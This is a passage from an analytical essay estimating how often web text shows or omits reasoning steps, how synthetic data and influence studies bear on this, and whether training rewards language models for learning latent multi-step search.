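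Only 11% of these questions were in mathematics. Another 13% were in computer science, 8% in philosophy, 7% in biology and 6% in physics, with the rest spread over dozens of other subjects. Counting only mathematical pages would therefore miss most of the web's visible reasoning.

### A rough estimate

None of these counts separates the steps that writers show from the steps they omit, so any estimate has to add assumptions. The most relevant figures are these:

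| Kind of text | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, in Hojel and colleagues' collection | documents | 0.49% |
| Good mathematics that shows reasoning, in the same collection | tokens | 0.12% |
| At least three of Liu and colleagues' five signs of reasoning | texts | roughly 0.026% or more |
| Key insight after the steps it explains, in An and colleagues' textbook sample | proofs | 16% to 17% |

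For worked reasoning, 0.12% is a reasonable low figure, since it covers only mathematics. If mathematics makes up 11% of all text with visible reasoning, as it does among Liu and colleagues' questions, the total is about 1.1% of tokens. This calculation assumes that two different selection rules pick out the same sort of text, and it applies a share of questions to tokens. It also counts every token in the selected documents, including tokens that aren't part of any reasoning. A fair guess therefore seems to be that 0.1% to 1% of text on the English-language web sets out extended reasoning. The share would be far larger if it included every sentence containing "because".

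The proofs suggest that text with omitted reasoning is rare. If each mathematical document contained one proof, and one proof in six gave its key insight too late, about one web document in 1,200 would contain such a proof. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because many mathematical pages have no proof and others have several. It also covers only one way of leaving out a step.

At the other extreme, almost every planned document leaves out some reasoning. A news story counts if it contains a percentage, a person's age or a "therefore". Suppose the average document had ten tokens that depend on an unwritten step. Omitted reasoning would then affect nearly all documents but only 1% of tokens. Ten is a guess, and could easily be several times too high or too low. If it is even roughly right, worked reasoning is mostly in long stretches of a few documents, while omitted reasoning is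 spread thinly across nearly all of them.

### Synthetic text in recent training mixtures

These figures describe the web, but developers no longer train models on the web as they find it. They use more of some kinds of text and have other models write additional text. To test the effect of choosing the text, Hojel and colleagues trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then compared different collections for the next 80 billion. With more general web text, the model solved 4.8% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and 4.4% of the competition problems in MATH. With selected mathematical text, it solved 21.3% and 11.0%. Such text makes up about a thousandth of the web, but it can have a large effect when it fills the last fifth of training.

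The gains can't all be due to visible reasoning, because the selection also favoured correct and well-written mathematics. FineMath, which another team assembled with specially trained classifiers, did even better, at 26.4% and 11.7%.

Synthetic text can make up a much larger part of the mixture. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which would be at least 40% of the mixture if all of it were included once.

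Most of this synthetic text is rephrased web pages (about 6.5 trillion tokens), multilingual text produced in a similar way (another trillion) and code (about 800 billion), rather than worked reasoning. DatologyAI's models rephrased pages by turning them into questions and answers, giving them a more instructive tone or reorganising them to make the information denser and easier to follow.

Such changes can either add or remove steps. For example, a model might turn the sentence about the price that rose from £40 to £50 into the question "By what percentage did the price rise?" with the answer "25%". This still leaves out the division, and the answer now appears without any working, like the "17" in the road puzzle. A model aiming for a more instructive tone might write that the rise is £10, which is a quarter of £40. Doing the division internally helps a predictor with the first version,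 while in the second it can predict the result from the written steps. A figure for the total amount of synthetic text doesn't show how much of each kind there is.

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report by Motif Technologies, gives a closer figure for written reasoning. The company trained a model with 314 billion parameters on about 12.5 trillion tokens, collected up to March 2026. It kept text focused on reasoning below 5% of the mixture, or about 625 billion tokens, so that the model would learn to reason without becoming too accustomed to reasoning traces. General web pages remained the largest component.

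The 5% is an upper limit, and the developers may have used much less. That limit would still allow at least several times as much written reasoning as the rough estimate gives for the web. Training began mostly with general text, and the developers then gradually increased the share of science, mathematics, code, synthetic questions and answers, and reasoning. After this initial training, they trained the model further on examples of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, counting only the model's side of the exchange towards the loss. The texts that a finished model learned from last therefore contain much more reasoning than the web does.

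It isn't clear how this affects latent planning, because more written traces give a model more text it can predict in easy steps, while more short questions and answers reward computing the steps internally. Training on both for the same kinds of problem may help a model learn to compute the steps internally. Stepwise internalization, which shortens written solutions one step at a time, had that effect on a small network. Ordinary mixtures don't shorten solutions this way, so the comparison is only suggestive.

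### Which documents influence a model's reasoning

A kind of text's share of the training data doesn't show how much a model learns from it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents affect how a model solves problems. Testing this directly, by removing a document and retraining the model, would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which estimate how the model's parameters, and therefore the probability of its answer, would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

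One study tested two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math problems involving arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations. It ranked 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the model's answer to each question.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning problems, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. The results of the intermediate steps didn't usually appear there either.

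In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. For the slope problems, the top 100 documents often included a formula or code for calculating a slope. Code was much more common among the most influential documents than in the training text as a whole, whether those documents made the answer more likely or less likely.

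A few worked examples can be useful for far more problems than they contain. The earlier counts also seem too narrow, because they leave out general formulas and short programs, which describe a procedure without working through a particular case.

Ruis and colleagues calculated influence on the whole reply, including its written steps, so their study is about how models learn to write reasoning and offers no direct evidence about how they learn to do it silently. All the problems were simple mathematics that the models could already solve reliably, and the shared influence was between problems of the same type. The influence scores are also approximations that leave out parts of the network. In a separate test, though, removing the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

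### What a rare omission is worth

The road puzzle shows how small the reward for a particular kind of omission can be. Finding the route instead of guessing among three neighbours saves 1.58 bits on the bare answer. For any omission, the average saving per token is

f × s / T

where f is the share of documents that contain it, s is the number of bits saved in each of them, and T is the average length of a document in tokens. Suppose that one document in a thousand contains such a puzzle and that documents have 1,000 tokens, close to the average in Hojel and colleagues' collection. The saving is then

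0.001 × 1.58 / 1,000 = 0.00000158

or about 1.6 millionths of a bit per token. No one would notice such a difference in a graph of the training loss.

One way to judge whether such a small gain justifies a special mechanism is to treat training as compression. A mechanism is worth having if it shortens the description of the text by more bits than it takes to describe the mechanism. The 17 trillion training tokens of Sirovatka and colleagues' model would include 17 million puzzles, and solving them all would save about 27 million bits. The small transformer in The Depth Ceiling, which learned three-step searches, has 1.6 million parameters, or about 26 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. A search mechanism as large as that entire network would therefore save about as many bits as it takes to describe.

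But gradient descent doesn't compare these two numbers. The size of a large model is fixed in advance, so using parameters for one mechanism means giving up whatever else they could have done. In a model with 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million are only 0.0004%, and the search would have to compete with a vast number of other small improvements.

Large models know many obscure facts, even though each one lowers the average loss much less than the puzzle does. If knowing a fact saves 10 bits in one document per million, the same formula gives a reduction of a hundred-millionth of a bit per token, less than a hundredth of the reduction from the puzzle. In Ruis and colleagues' study, answers to different factual questions mostly relied on different sets of documents, which also suggests that models keep a great deal of knowledge that helps them predict only a few texts.

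A model can learn a fact gradually, however. When it raises the probability of the right name from 1% to 2%, its loss on that name falls by one bit, and the loss can fall further each time the model sees the fact again. A model can't learn a search gradually in this way if all the puzzles have the same depth, as in the star-graph experiments. The largest batches in Sirovatka and colleagues' training had about 134 million tokens, so each would include only about 134 of these puzzles. Those puzzles would have to push the network towards a complete search while the rest of the batch pushed it in other directions.

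The variety of human omissions would be a bigger obstacle than the total number of examples. The small transformer learned to search three steps from 100,000 puzzles, and a large training run would contain 17 million examples. But if those examples belonged to 1,000 kinds that had nothing in common, there would be 17,000 of each, and with 100,000 kinds there would be only 170 of each.

### One mechanism for many kinds of omission

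If one mechanism helps predict many kinds of text, the gains add up, while the network has to build the mechanism only once. Subtraction, for example, helps predict ages at death, price changes, the lengths of wars and election margins. If one document in ten contains such a figure and working it out saves three bits, the average gain is 0.0003 bits per token, about 190 times the gain from the road puzzle.

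Hubinger and colleagues' toy model relies on the same point. Claude 3.5 Haiku's final-digit features are a real example. They help predict both written sums and journal citations, so they can be worth learning even if neither kind of text would be enough on its own.

GPT-4o learned to solve deeper star graphs than the small transformer did, and from far fewer puzzles, which suggests the same thing. Its earlier training on general text may have taught it parts of a search that it could combine quickly. But GPT-4o is also a far larger network, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

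It is harder to judge how much different omissions have in common. Learning to fill in a missing subtraction doesn't help a model identify a murderer, and a bound on |x + 3| has little to do with why someone chose a detergent. But many omissions share a very short pattern, in which the model looks something up and uses the result to look up something else. This pattern is constantly useful for predicting text, and the fairly easy omissions that follow from Grice's maxim are mostly of this kind. Ruis and colleagues found shared influence between problems that use the same procedure, but this is much weaker sharing than a single search mechanism for chess, proofs and detective novels.

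The reward for each additional step depends on how often writers leave out chains of at least that length. Suppose that one document in ten omits a single step that matters, and that each further step makes such omissions half as common. One document in 640 would then omit seven steps, which is still more common than the road puzzle in the calculation above. If each further step instead makes them ten times rarer, only one document in ten million would omit seven, or about 1,700 in a 17-trillion-token run. The argument for a deep general search depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth, and counts of mathematical pages or reasoning-rich texts don't measure that rate.

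Models in the star-graph experiments could often run a search for more steps than they had trained on. Frequent short omissions in the training text could therefore be enough for a model to learn a mechanism that also works on somewhat longer ones, as long as the network has enough layers to repeat it.
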